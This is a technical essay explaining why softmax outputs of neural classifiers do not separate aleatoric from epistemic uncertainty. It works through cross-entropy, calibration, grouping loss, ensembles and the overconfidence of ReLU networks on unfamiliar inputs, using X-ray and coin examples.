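# Why softmax outputs capture only aleatoric uncertainty in neural classifiers, and what epistemic uncertainty would require

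## Two kinds of uncertainty and what a softmax classifier is trained to output

A neural network classifier sorts inputs, such as images or passages of text, into a fixed set of classes. Its last step is usually a softmax layer, which converts the network's raw scores into one probability per class. People often use these probabilities to measure how uncertain a prediction is. Whether this works depends on the kind of uncertainty they mean, because a probability of 50% can arise in two different ways.

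Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, describe a network that predicts from an X-ray of a bone whether the patient will need a cast. For one scan it outputs 50%. The scan may be ambiguous, meaning that half of the patients whose scans look like this one go on to need a cast, and nobody could predict better from the image alone. Or the scan may be clear to a radiologist, but the network was trained on too few like it to tell whether the patient will certainly need a cast or certainly not. The output is the same in both cases, but a doctor would want to respond differently, for example by ordering another test for the ambiguous scan and asking a radiologist about the clear one.

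Let $x$ be the input, $\hat p(x)$ the softmax output, and $p^*(x)$ the true probability of each label given $x$. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is the uncertainty about the label that would remain even if we knew $p^*(x)$ exactly. *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty about $p^*(x)$ itself, which more data or a better model could reduce. For the ambiguous scan, $p^*(x)$ is 50–50 and $\hat p(x)$ matches it, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. For the clear scan, $p^*(x)$ puts all the probability on one label, so there is no aleatoric uncertainty, and the 50–50 output comes entirely from epistemic uncertainty about which label that is.

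Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare two questions with the same possible answers. One is whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and the other is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but a dictionary settles only the question about the word.

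Most real tasks involve both kinds of uncertainty. In medical imaging, *MedFormer-UR* (2026) lists image noise, low contrast, unclear tissue boundaries and disagreement between human observers as aleatoric sources. The epistemic sources it lists are small datasets, rare diseases, and scanners or hospitals that differ from those in the training data.

### From an input to class probabilities

A network with $K$ classes first maps the input to $K$ real numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, known as logits. A logit can have any size and either sign. The softmax function exponentiates each one, which makes it positive, and divides by the total, which makes the results sum to one:

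$$\hat p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the X-ray network chooses between a cast, a splint and no treatment, and for some scan produces the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.665 for a cast, 0.245 for a splint and 0.090 for no treatment. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits and the extra factor of $e^{10}$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. *MedFormer-UR* states that softmax probabilities encode relative preference among classes and do not quantify the evidence behind a prediction.

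The usual way to compress such a vector into one number is its Shannon entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k,$$

which is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the three-way prediction above has an entropy of 0.83, out of a maximum of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. The 50% prediction about the cast has an entropy of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, for the ambiguous scan and the clear one alike. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that entropy mainly reflects how peaked a distribution is, and so how predictable the outcome of a random experiment is. That places it closer to aleatoric uncertainty than to a lack of knowledge.

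### What cross-entropy training aims at

The training set pairs each input with a label, not with $p^*(x)$. The standard loss for one pair is the cross-entropy, $-\log \hat p_y(x)$, where $\hat p_y(x)$ is the probability that the network gave to the label $y$ that occurred. In the three-way example, the loss is $-\log 0.665 \approx 0.41$ if the patient got a cast and 2.41 if the patient needed no treatment. Training changes the network's weights step by step to lower the average loss over the training set.

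This leads to probabilities even though each label records only which class occurred. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $\hat p_k - 1$ for the class that occurred and $\hat p_k$ for every other class. Training on the label "cast" therefore raises the logit for a cast and lowers the other two, while training on "splint" changes the logits in a different direction. If the same scan came up many times, with labels occurring at their true rates, the average derivative would be $\hat p_k - p^*_k$, which is zero for every class exactly when the output equals the true probabilities.

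One can see the same thing in the expected loss itself, which splits into two terms:

$$-\sum_k p^*_k \log \hat p_k \;=\; H(p^*) \;+\; \sum_k p^*_k \log \frac{p^*_k}{\hat p_k}.$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to the predicted ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. The network cannot change $H(p^*)$, the entropy of the true probabilities, so this entropy is the lowest possible expected loss, reached when the network predicts $p^*$. If 70% of patients with a given scan need a cast, predicting 70% gives an expected loss of 0.611, compared with 0.693 for predicting 50% and 0.765 for predicting 90%.

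A loss whose expected value is lowest at the true probabilities is a *proper scoring rule*. Cross-entropy and squared error are both proper, but not every loss is. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) describe a learner that guesses a label at random from its own predicted probabilities and incurs a loss of 1 for each wrong guess. Its expected loss on a label $y$ is $1 - \hat p_y$. For the 70% scan, predicting the true 70% gives an average loss of 0.42, while predicting 100% gives only 0.30, so training on this loss would encourage false certainty.

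This argument identifies the target of training but does not guarantee that a network reaches it. It assumes many labels for one input, whereas a typical dataset has at most one label per input. Bengs and colleagues note that, in principle, one cannot estimate a probability from a single observation. Estimating it requires assuming some regularity, so that the outcomes for similar inputs count as evidence about this one. That can work well when the training set has many similar scans, but softmax still returns a vector that sums to one when there are hardly any.

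### Labels, probabilities and beliefs about probabilities

It helps to keep three levels apart, following a scheme that Bengs and colleagues set out.

| Level | What it contains | For the X-ray | Is there a true value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: observed labels | A class $y$ | "Cast" | Yes, and the dataset records it |
| 1: probabilities over labels | A vector such as $\hat p(x)$ | "50% cast" | Yes, $p^*(x)$, but nobody observes it |
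| 2: beliefs about those probabilities | A second-order distribution $Q$ | "Either 0% or 100%, equally likely" | No |

A softmax output belongs to level 1, as does aleatoric uncertainty, which is the spread of $p^*(x)$. Epistemic uncertainty needs level 2, where a distribution $Q$ (the Dirichlet family is the standard choice) describes how plausible each candidate for $p^*(x)$ is. A good $Q$ would concentrate at 50% for the ambiguous scan, but put half its weight at 0% and half at 100% for the clear scan that the network cannot classify. Both average to 50%, and level 1 keeps only that average. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases to a patient consulting several doctors who all say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis, or several who make contradictory diagnoses.

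Only the labels at level 0 are observable. Each label is a draw from $p^*(x)$, so the labels carry information about level 1. Nothing similar connects level 1 to level 2. Fitting $Q$ in the ordinary statistical way would require a sample of different probability vectors drawn from $Q$. Bengs and colleagues point out that no such sample can exist, because $p^*(x)$ is fixed for a given input. $Q$ describes a learner's knowledge of $p^*(x)$, so two learners with different data or assumptions can reasonably have different $Q$s.

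A common claim is that softmax outputs capture only aleatoric uncertainty. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) argues that this is because a single distribution over labels assumes precise knowledge of how inputs map to outputs. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) similarly argues that the predictor commits to one hypothesis, and therefore to the one distribution that hypothesis gives. Published versions of the claim, many of them collected in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026), do not all agree. Van Amersfoort and colleagues wrote in 2020 that aleatoric uncertainty is the only kind one can reliably get from the softmax distribution, while Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the softmax output reflects total uncertainty, both aleatoric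 and epistemic.

The clear scan suggests how both descriptions could seem right. Taken at face value, the network's 50% for this scan is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, meaning that half of such patients need a cast. That estimate is badly wrong, and the network produced it because of what it had failed to learn.

### The distinction depends on the inputs and the model

The true probabilities $p^*(x)$ are conditional on $x$, so they change when $x$ contains something new. Suppose a second X-ray, taken from the side, always settles the diagnosis for patients whose front view is ambiguous. With the front view alone, $p^*(x)$ is 50–50 for these patients, and no number of extra front views will change that. With both views, $p^*(x)$ is 0 or 1 and no aleatoric uncertainty remains. Heiss and colleagues give the example of a model that uses a house's price and floor area to predict whether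 it will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and floor area have different outcomes, and adding the location explains much of that variation. An extra measurement can never raise the entropy of $p^*(x)$ on average over the inputs, though it may do so for a particular input.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap along one feature but separate completely when a second feature is added. They observe that the second feature also makes the model harder to fit, so it needs more data. Adding features therefore tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty. The randomness of the coin toss also depends on what the description includes. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could arguably predict the result better than chance.

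Whether error caused by the choice of model counts as aleatoric or epistemic is partly a dispute about words. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a straight line fitted to data that follow a curve. Some error remains however much data one collects. One school calls this error aleatoric because even the best model in the chosen class cannot remove it, while another disagrees because a curved model would. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) takes the first view and defines aleatoric uncertainty as what is irreducible within the chosen modelling framework. Under the definitions given earlier, the error is epistemic, since $p^*(x)$ depends on the inputs and not on the model fitted to them. The dispute matters less for neural networks because, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue, such flexible models can usually come close to the true function in principle, so most of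 the epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to find it.

Collecting more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, described it as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data", but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a counterexample. There are two possible inputs, 0 and 1. Every training example has input 0, and its label is a fair coin flip. At input 1, the label always equals a hidden bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and has no effect on the labels at input 0. The uncertainty about the label at input 1 is therefore one full bit, and none of it is aleatoric, since anyone who knew the hidden bit would predict the label perfectly. Any number of further examples from the same source would leave this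 uncertainty unchanged, while a single label at input 1 would remove it.

The counterexample is extreme, but Young also proves a milder version in which the labels at input 1 are slightly noisy and a small fraction of the training examples come from there. The uncertainty then shrinks as the dataset grows, but $n$ examples barely reduce it unless that fraction is at least of order $1/n$. Describing uncertainty as "reducible with more data" is therefore incomplete without specifying which data. Young distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce from epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce. If a hospital's training scans all come from adults, uncertainty about children's bones could be mostly of the second kind.

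### Where the terms come from

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Earthquake risk analysts have used the pair widely since the 1980s, according to *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*. In *Recommendations for PSHA*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) built their guidance for nuclear plants and other critical sites around the distinction, but admitted that it was "somewhat arbitrary". A review panel agreed, observing in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* that replacing a model of random earthquakes with a detailed model of poorly known faults would leave the total uncertainty about the same but make far more of it epistemic. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) called uncertainty epistemic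 if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, and aleatory otherwise. The distinction reached machine learning through work such as that of Senge and colleagues on medical decisions in 2014, and Kendall and Gal took it up for deep learning in 2017. They described a classifier's usual output as "normalised score vectors, which do not necessarily capture model uncertainty".

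## Why the softmax output cannot show how well its probabilities are known

A network that outputs 50% for an X-ray may have learned that probability from thousands of similar scans or from two. The softmax output does not show which, for four reasons. Training preserves the fraction of examples with each label but not the number of examples. The output has no spare number that could record that count. One label per input often does not provide enough information to distinguish the two cases. Averaging the outputs of several models discards the information in their disagreement.

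### The number of examples drops out

Coin tossing is the simplest case of classification, as Bengs and colleagues point out, because it amounts to seeing one input over and over. Suppose one coin lands heads once in 2 tosses, and another lands heads 1,000 times in 2,000. If a model gives heads the probability $q$, its average cross-entropy over $n$ tosses with $h$ heads is

$$-\frac{h}{n}\log q - \left(1-\frac{h}{n}\right)\log(1-q).$$

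The loss depends on the number of tosses only through the fraction $h/n$, which is 0.5 for both coins. The two loss curves are therefore identical, with their minimum at $q = 0.5$.

The two datasets nevertheless support 0.5 to very different degrees. One head followed by one tail has a probability of 0.25 if $q$ is 0.5 and 0.24 if $q$ is 0.6, so two tosses are hardly evidence against 0.6. The 2,000 tosses are only $0.96^{1000}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-18}$, times as probable if $q$ is 0.6 as if it is 0.5, which practically rules 0.6 out. The datasets differ in how fast the fit worsens as $q$ moves away from its best value, but training returns only the best value. A later section introduces the Beta distribution, which describes how the fit worsens exactly.

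A neural network pools the labels of similar inputs, so the number of tosses corresponds roughly to the number of training scans that resemble the new one. Those scans affect the network's weights, but the output doesn't show how many there were.

Training methods that discourage extreme predictions do let the number of observations influence the output. Laplace's rule, for example, adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail before computing the fraction. A coin with 2 heads in 2 tosses then gets a probability of 3/4 instead of 1. But a coin with 1,499 heads in 1,998 tosses gets 1,500/2,000, which is also 3/4. The sample size affects the prediction, but nobody can recover it from the 75% alone.

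### The output has no number to spare

Since $K$ class probabilities must sum to one, only $K-1$ of them can vary freely, and specifying the probabilities takes all of these, leaving none to show how well the probabilities are known. With two classes, only one number can vary. If the network lowered it from 90% to 70% to signal doubt, a reader could not distinguish the result from a well-supported 70%. A proper scoring rule would also penalise the change whenever 90% was the correct probability.

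The network computes $K$ logits, one more number than the probabilities require. Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit leaves the output unchanged because the factor $e^c$ cancels, as in the previous section's example with logits 12, 11 and 10.

The common level of the logits could therefore hold a measure of confidence without changing the probabilities, but cross-entropy does not train the network to use it this way. The loss depends on the logits only through the softmax output, so it stays the same when all the logits rise or fall together. The derivatives in the previous section, $\hat p_k - 1$ for the class that occurred and $\hat p_k$ for the others, also show this because they always sum to zero. Training may still change the common level as a side effect of other changes to the weights, but the change in level does not itself improve the fit to the labels.

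*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) shows how the extra number in the logits, which softmax discards, could represent how well the class probabilities are known. A Dirichlet distribution over class-probability vectors has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class. Its mean for class $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$, the sum of the parameters, is called the precision. A higher precision concentrates the distribution around its mean. If we set $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, the mean is exactly the softmax output, so any softmax classifier can also be read as predicting a Dirichlet distribution. The logits 2, 1 and 0 then give a precision of about 11, while 12, 11 and 10 give the same mean with a precision of about 245,000. The higher precision would mean that the probabilities are known almost exactly rather than loosely guessed, but the cross-entropy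 is the same for both sets of logits on every label. Malinin and Gales therefore describe the precision as "degenerate under standard cross-entropy training", and they changed the loss to train it.

Some researchers use the logits as they are. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* computes an energy score, which in its simplest form is $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, the logarithm of the same precision. In one example, a network classified two small photographs from a dataset with 100 classes. It classified the first correctly, with a highest softmax probability of 1.0. It ranked the true class of the second 27th, yet its highest probability was still 0.998. The energy scores were much further apart, at 32.49 and 14.08. The paper also used the score to adjust prediction sets, which are lists of classes built to include the true one with a chosen frequency. For one standard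 method with a frequency of 95%, this shortened the average list from 8.17 classes to 6.18.

The logits held useful information in these experiments, but the paper's broader claim seems too strong. It argues that the score is a valid measure of epistemic uncertainty because it equals, up to a constant, the log-density of inputs that the model implies. Adding the same number to all of an input's logits changes the score but not the predictions or the training loss, so choosing a different number for each input could give the model almost any implied density. Whether the score tracks how familiar an input is depends on the architecture and training procedure, and one has to check it by experiment.

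### One label per input does not separate ambiguity from ignorance

Giving the network a richer output and training it on the same data may not solve both problems, because the data can also lack the necessary information. Ahdritz and colleagues consider a large group of X-rays, with no scan repeated, that all get a prediction of 50% and that the network cannot tell apart. In one version, every scan is ambiguous, with a true probability of 50%, while in another, half of the patients certainly need a cast and the other half certainly do not.

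A scan drawn at random from either group has a 50% chance of being labeled "cast", independently of the other draws. A thousand labels from either group therefore follow the same distribution as a thousand tosses of a fair coin, and no statistical test on those labels can distinguish the groups. The best prediction for both is 50%, with an expected cross-entropy of 0.693. Two independent labels for each scan would reveal the difference, as a later section explains.

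Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, illustrate the same problem with the well-known drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces. One set contains only such drawings, while the other mixes clear vases with clear faces. They measure the difference using the law of total variance. With two classes, let $p^*$ be the true probability of the first class and $m$ its average over the group. Then

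$$m(1-m) = \mathbb{E}\left[p^*(1-p^*)\right] + \mathrm{Var}(p^*).$$

The left side is the variance of a label drawn from the group. The first term on the right is the average aleatoric uncertainty, and the second is the epistemic uncertainty of a predictor that cannot distinguish the group's members. Single labels determine $m$, and therefore the left side, but not how much each term on the right contributes.

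Most real groups would fall between the two extremes. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 60% to a group of patients, some of whom certainly have cancer while the others have a risk of only 20%. The two subgroups must be equally large for the average to be 60%, which gives the last row of this table.

| Group | True probabilities | Prediction | Total variance | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
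|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scans | 50% for every patient | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Clear scans, mixed | 100% for half, 0% for half | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cancer patients | 100% for half, 20% for half | 60% | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The argument assumes that the network cannot tell the scans apart. A better network, trained on the same single labels, might learn that a faint line in the image separates the patients who need a cast from those who do not. The uncertainty about the mixed group would then disappear, which is why it counts as epistemic. Until someone finds such a feature, the labels do not show whether one exists.

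### Calibration permits this averaging

People often check a classifier's probabilities by testing its calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same probability vector $s$, each class occurs with the frequency that $s$ gives it:

$$P(Y = k \mid \hat p(X) = s) = s_k \quad \text{for every class } k.$$

The 50% predictions for the ambiguous group and the mixed group both pass this test. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) explains why, using an equivalent definition of calibration. A classifier is calibrated if we can sort the inputs into groups so that its prediction for each input equals the average of $p^*$ over that input's group. The definition does not limit how coarse the groups may be, so a calibrated classifier can ignore much of its input. In the extreme case, if 30% of all patients need a cast, a classifier that outputs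 30% for everyone is perfectly calibrated.

The error that remains in a calibrated classifier is known as *grouping loss*. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a result that splits the expected value of a strictly proper scoring rule into three parts. For cross-entropy, with $c(x)$ as the actual class frequencies among inputs that get the same prediction as $x$, they are as follows:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c \,\|\, \hat p)\right]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, c)\right]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[H(p^*)\right]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

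Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. The three parts are 0, 0 and 0.693 for the ambiguous scans, and 0, 0.693 and 0 for the mixed scans. The sum is the same, so the test loss cannot be used to tell which group one has. High accuracy does not show that the probabilities are correct either. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a classifier that outputs only 0.2 or 0.7. Its probability is wrong for every input, even though it is calibrated and always makes the best possible decision.

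They also found grouping loss in real networks, using a method that needs only one label per input. The method collects inputs that a network classified with similar confidence, splits them into regions using the network's internal features, and compares how often the network was right in each region. If predictions made with 70% confidence are right 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another, there must be grouping loss. They tested 15 image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs from the ImageNet dataset. Most had substantial grouping loss on 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object, but little or none on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Similarly, a text classifier had more grouping loss on topics that were new to it than on topics it had trained on.

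These results show that single labels can reveal epistemic uncertainty when the inputs contain a usable clue. The method detects only differences that its regions capture, so it cannot confirm that epistemic uncertainty is absent. A low estimate on ordinary photographs is therefore weaker evidence than a high estimate on paintings.

A common way to improve calibration is *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by a number $T$ before applying the softmax:

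$$\hat p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

One chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples held back from training. A value above 1 makes the predictions less confident. For example, dividing the logits 2, 1 and 0 by $T = 2$ changes the probabilities from 67%, 24% and 9% to 51%, 31% and 19%. Since $T$ is the same for every input, two scans that had the same prediction before the change still have the same prediction afterwards. A two-class prediction of 50% stays at 50%, because its logits are equal and dividing them by $T$ keeps them equal.

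The same limitation applies to any correction that uses only the softmax output. Such a correction can remove calibration loss, but it cannot separate inputs that already have the same output. Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied isotonic regression, a flexible correction of this kind, to their image classifiers. One network became calibrated overall but remained strongly overconfident in one part of its feature space and underconfident in another. The estimated grouping loss did not change. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* also notes that temperature scaling can improve calibration on familiar data but does not address epistemic uncertainty.

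Calibration is still useful. In the statistics blog post *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, Jessica observes that someone who bases a decision only on a calibrated prediction can do no better than treat it as the true probability. If a doctor must choose between a cast and no cast knowing only that the prediction is 50%, the best choice is the same for the ambiguous group and the mixed group. The difference between the groups matters when the doctor has another option, such as asking a radiologist.

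### Without assumptions, more data does not help

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that even many single labels cannot put a reliable margin of error around each probability without assumptions about how the data arise. Suppose a method uses a training set to output an interval for the true probability that a new input has label 1 rather than 0. If the interval contains that probability at least 90% of the time, averaged over training sets and new inputs, whatever the distribution of the data, then it must also contain the label itself at least 90% of the time. This result holds whenever no individual input has a positive probability of occurring, so that no input repeats.

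The reason is similar to the argument about the two groups of scans. In one imagined world, every scan has a true probability of 50%. In another, a separate fair coin toss fixed each possible scan's label in advance, so every true probability is 0 or 1. Because no scan repeats, training sets from the two worlds look the same, and a method will produce the same intervals from them. In the second world, the true probability equals the label, so intervals that contain the true probability at least 90% of the time must contain the label that often. They must then contain the label at least 90% of the time in the first world too.

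This makes the intervals very wide. If the true probability is 50% for every input, a 90% interval must have an average length of at least 0.9, however many training examples there are. A method that ignores the data can do equally well by giving the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and an empty interval otherwise. Short intervals are possible only when the labels are nearly certain. Barber's formula gives a minimum average length of 0.5 if the true probability is 10% everywhere, and 0.05 if it is 1% everywhere.

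The theorem does not apply to the coin tossed 2,000 times, because the same input repeats. Nor does it prevent a network from estimating probabilities well. If similar inputs have similar true probabilities, a method can combine their labels to produce good estimates and short, valid intervals. If that assumption fails, the intervals may be wrong, and a dataset with one label per input may not reveal the failure. An ensemble or Bayesian model trained on single labels has the same limitation. It can represent epistemic uncertainty, but its estimate of that uncertainty depends partly on assumptions built into its design about how probabilities vary between inputs.

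### Averaging several models discards their disagreement

Unlike a single network, an ensemble produces more than one probability vector for each input. Suppose 30 networks classify patients as needing a cast, a splint or no treatment. For one patient, all 30 assign each option a probability of one third. For another, ten assign a probability of 1 to a cast, ten to a splint and ten to no treatment. Heiss and colleagues describe the first pattern as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic. In both cases the average prediction is one third for each option, with the maximum entropy of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

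The average of an ensemble's predictions is a single probability vector, like one network's softmax output, so it doesn't show how much the networks disagreed. Malinin and Gales point out that, for second-order distributions in general, averaging over the possible probability vectors hides whether they were tightly clustered or widely spread. To find out, we have to compare the individual predictions before averaging them. Training one softmax network to imitate an ensemble's average, which people sometimes do to save computation, loses the disagreement for the same reason.

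Averaging is nevertheless a sensible way to make predictions. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the predicted probabilities, so the loss of the average prediction is never higher than the average loss of the individual ones. If we judge a system only by its loss on labels, we have no reason to keep the spread of the individual predictions. Jessica's post makes a similar observation, that a single best estimate is enough when expected loss is the only standard. Any reason to keep the spread must come from other uses, such as deciding what data to collect or finding out why a model fails.

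### What softmax entropy measures

The claim that softmax outputs capture *only* aleatoric uncertainty needs some qualification. The entropy of the output, $H(\hat p)$, is sure to equal the aleatoric uncertainty, $H(p^*)$, only if the output equals the true probabilities. For a calibrated classifier, taking the average over all inputs that receive the same prediction $\hat p$ gives

$$H(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}\left[H(p^*) \mid \hat p\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, \hat p) \mid \hat p\right].$$

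The first term on the right is the average aleatoric uncertainty. The second is epistemic and comes from the classifier's failure to separate inputs with different true probabilities. The softmax entropy is their sum, the total uncertainty. For the cancer patients with a predicted risk of 60%, the entropy is 0.673, of which 0.250 is aleatoric and 0.423 is epistemic. Treating the whole entropy as aleatoric would overstate the aleatoric uncertainty by a factor of almost three.

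The same is true of the coin that landed heads on both of its tosses. If the coins in circulation have biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, Laplace's 75% is calibrated, because three quarters of the coins with this record will land heads next time. The figure is a good summary of the total uncertainty about the next toss, which combines the randomness of a biased coin with our ignorance of the bias.

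If the classifier is not calibrated, its entropy need not match either quantity. A network that gives a cast a probability of 99%, for a patient who certainly does not need one, has an entropy of only 0.056 and a very large error. In other cases, the entropy is high for the wrong reason. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) describes an experiment with three classes and a test input that moves along several paths. At a point equally far from the centres of all three classes, the softmax entropy was at its maximum of 1, and the aleatoric uncertainty, on the same scale, was 0.994. At the far end of one path the entropy was again at its maximum, but the aleatoric uncertainty was zero. Along part of another path, the aleatoric uncertainty stayed constant while the entropy rose from 0.69 to 0.99, so the whole increase was epistemic. (The next section examines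 whether entropy reliably rises on unfamiliar inputs.)

Researchers can still describe the softmax output as aleatoric because of what a probability vector represents, which is an estimate with no margin of error. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) write in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* that a probabilistic model captures aleatoric uncertainty about the outcome but "pretends full certainty" about the distribution itself. Johnson and colleagues and Ahdritz and colleagues instead consider what produced the probabilities. A well-trained network's probabilities reflect everything that makes the label hard to predict, including the network's own failure to distinguish some inputs. For that reason, Ahdritz and colleagues describe ordinary calibration as a guarantee about total uncertainty only.

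The two accounts are compatible. The 50% for the clear scan in the previous section was an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty that was wrong because of a lack of knowledge. Both groups of researchers agree that a single probability vector does not show how much of its uncertainty comes from each source, and both use second-order predictions to separate them.

Some of the disagreement is only about terms. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) averages a second-order distribution into one probability vector and defines aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of that vector. The claim that softmax captures only aleatoric uncertainty is then true by definition. But the definition also gives the clear scan, with half the weight on each certain answer, the highest possible aleatoric uncertainty, although neither answer involves any randomness. Most of the other work discussed here would call this entropy total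 uncertainty.

A hospital that treats high softmax entropy as purely aleatoric may conclude that more scans or a better network would not help, which would be a mistake for the mixed group. Low entropy is easier to interpret if the classifier is calibrated on the inputs in question. When such a classifier outputs 99%, the aleatoric and epistemic parts add up to an average of only 0.056 over the inputs that receive that prediction. Neither part can be negative, so both are small on average.

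## Whether softmax confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs

A practical objection to the previous section is that networks often become less confident on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike their training data. In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel used this to build a simple detector that flags an input as unfamiliar if its highest softmax probability is low. As *VOLTA* (2026) recounts, they tested it on images, text and speech, and found that the highest softmax probability was typically higher for correctly classified examples than for misclassified or unfamiliar ones. The detector should not work if softmax outputs contained no information about epistemic uncertainty.

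Researchers usually score a detector of unfamiliar inputs by its AUROC, the probability that it assigns a higher uncertainty to a randomly chosen unfamiliar input than to a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports that softmax confidence scores between 75% and 99% across datasets and architectures, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points.

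### Nothing forces confidence to fall

Suppose a classifier uses one measurement $x$ to sort patients into two equally common groups. The measurement is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and its mean is −1 in group A and 1 in group B. The log-odds of group B are $2x$, so a network with logits $2x$ for B and 0 for A gives the true probabilities. Its confidence in B is 0.5 at $x=0$, 0.88 at $x=1$, and about $1 - 2\times10^{-9}$ at $x=10$.

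A measurement of 10 is nine standard deviations above the average for group B, so the training set will contain nothing like it. It probably comes from a faulty instrument or from a kind of patient who belongs to neither group. The network still gives group B a probability close to 1, because it extends the formula that fits the data near zero. Training does little to discourage this, since a function that equals $2x$ between −5 and 5 and returns to zero outside that range would have practically the same training loss.

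*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that the same thing happens in a large class of deep networks. A ReLU network alternates linear maps with a function that replaces negative numbers by zero. Which numbers get replaced depends on the input, and this divides the input space into finitely many convex regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function plus a constant, $z_k = v_k \cdot x + a_k$. The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region, which is a very weak condition for a trained network. Under this assumption, for almost every input $x$, the softmax probability of some class at $\alpha x$ approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows without bound.

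To see why, follow the points $\alpha x$ outwards. Once this path leaves a region it cannot come back, because a convex region that contains two points also contains everything between them. Since there are finitely many regions, the path must eventually stay in one of them for good. There the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$. If $m$ is the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$, its probability is

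$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq m} e^{\alpha (v_j - v_m)\cdot x \,+\, a_j - a_m}}.$$

Each $(v_j - v_m)\cdot x$ is negative, so the exponentials approach zero as $\alpha$ grows. (The word "almost" excludes inputs where two classes tie for the largest value.) Temperature scaling divides the exponents by a constant, so a larger $\alpha$ cancels its effect.

High confidence on unfamiliar inputs comes from the logits, not from the softmax function itself. Hein and colleagues also considered radial basis function networks, which compute each logit as a weighted sum of terms that shrink with the distance from a training point. Far from all the training points, the logits approach zero, so softmax gives nearly equal probabilities.

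The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel intensities have a maximum and an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of object. When they moved the scaled noise back into the valid range of intensities, both networks were still more than 95% confident on over 98% of the images.

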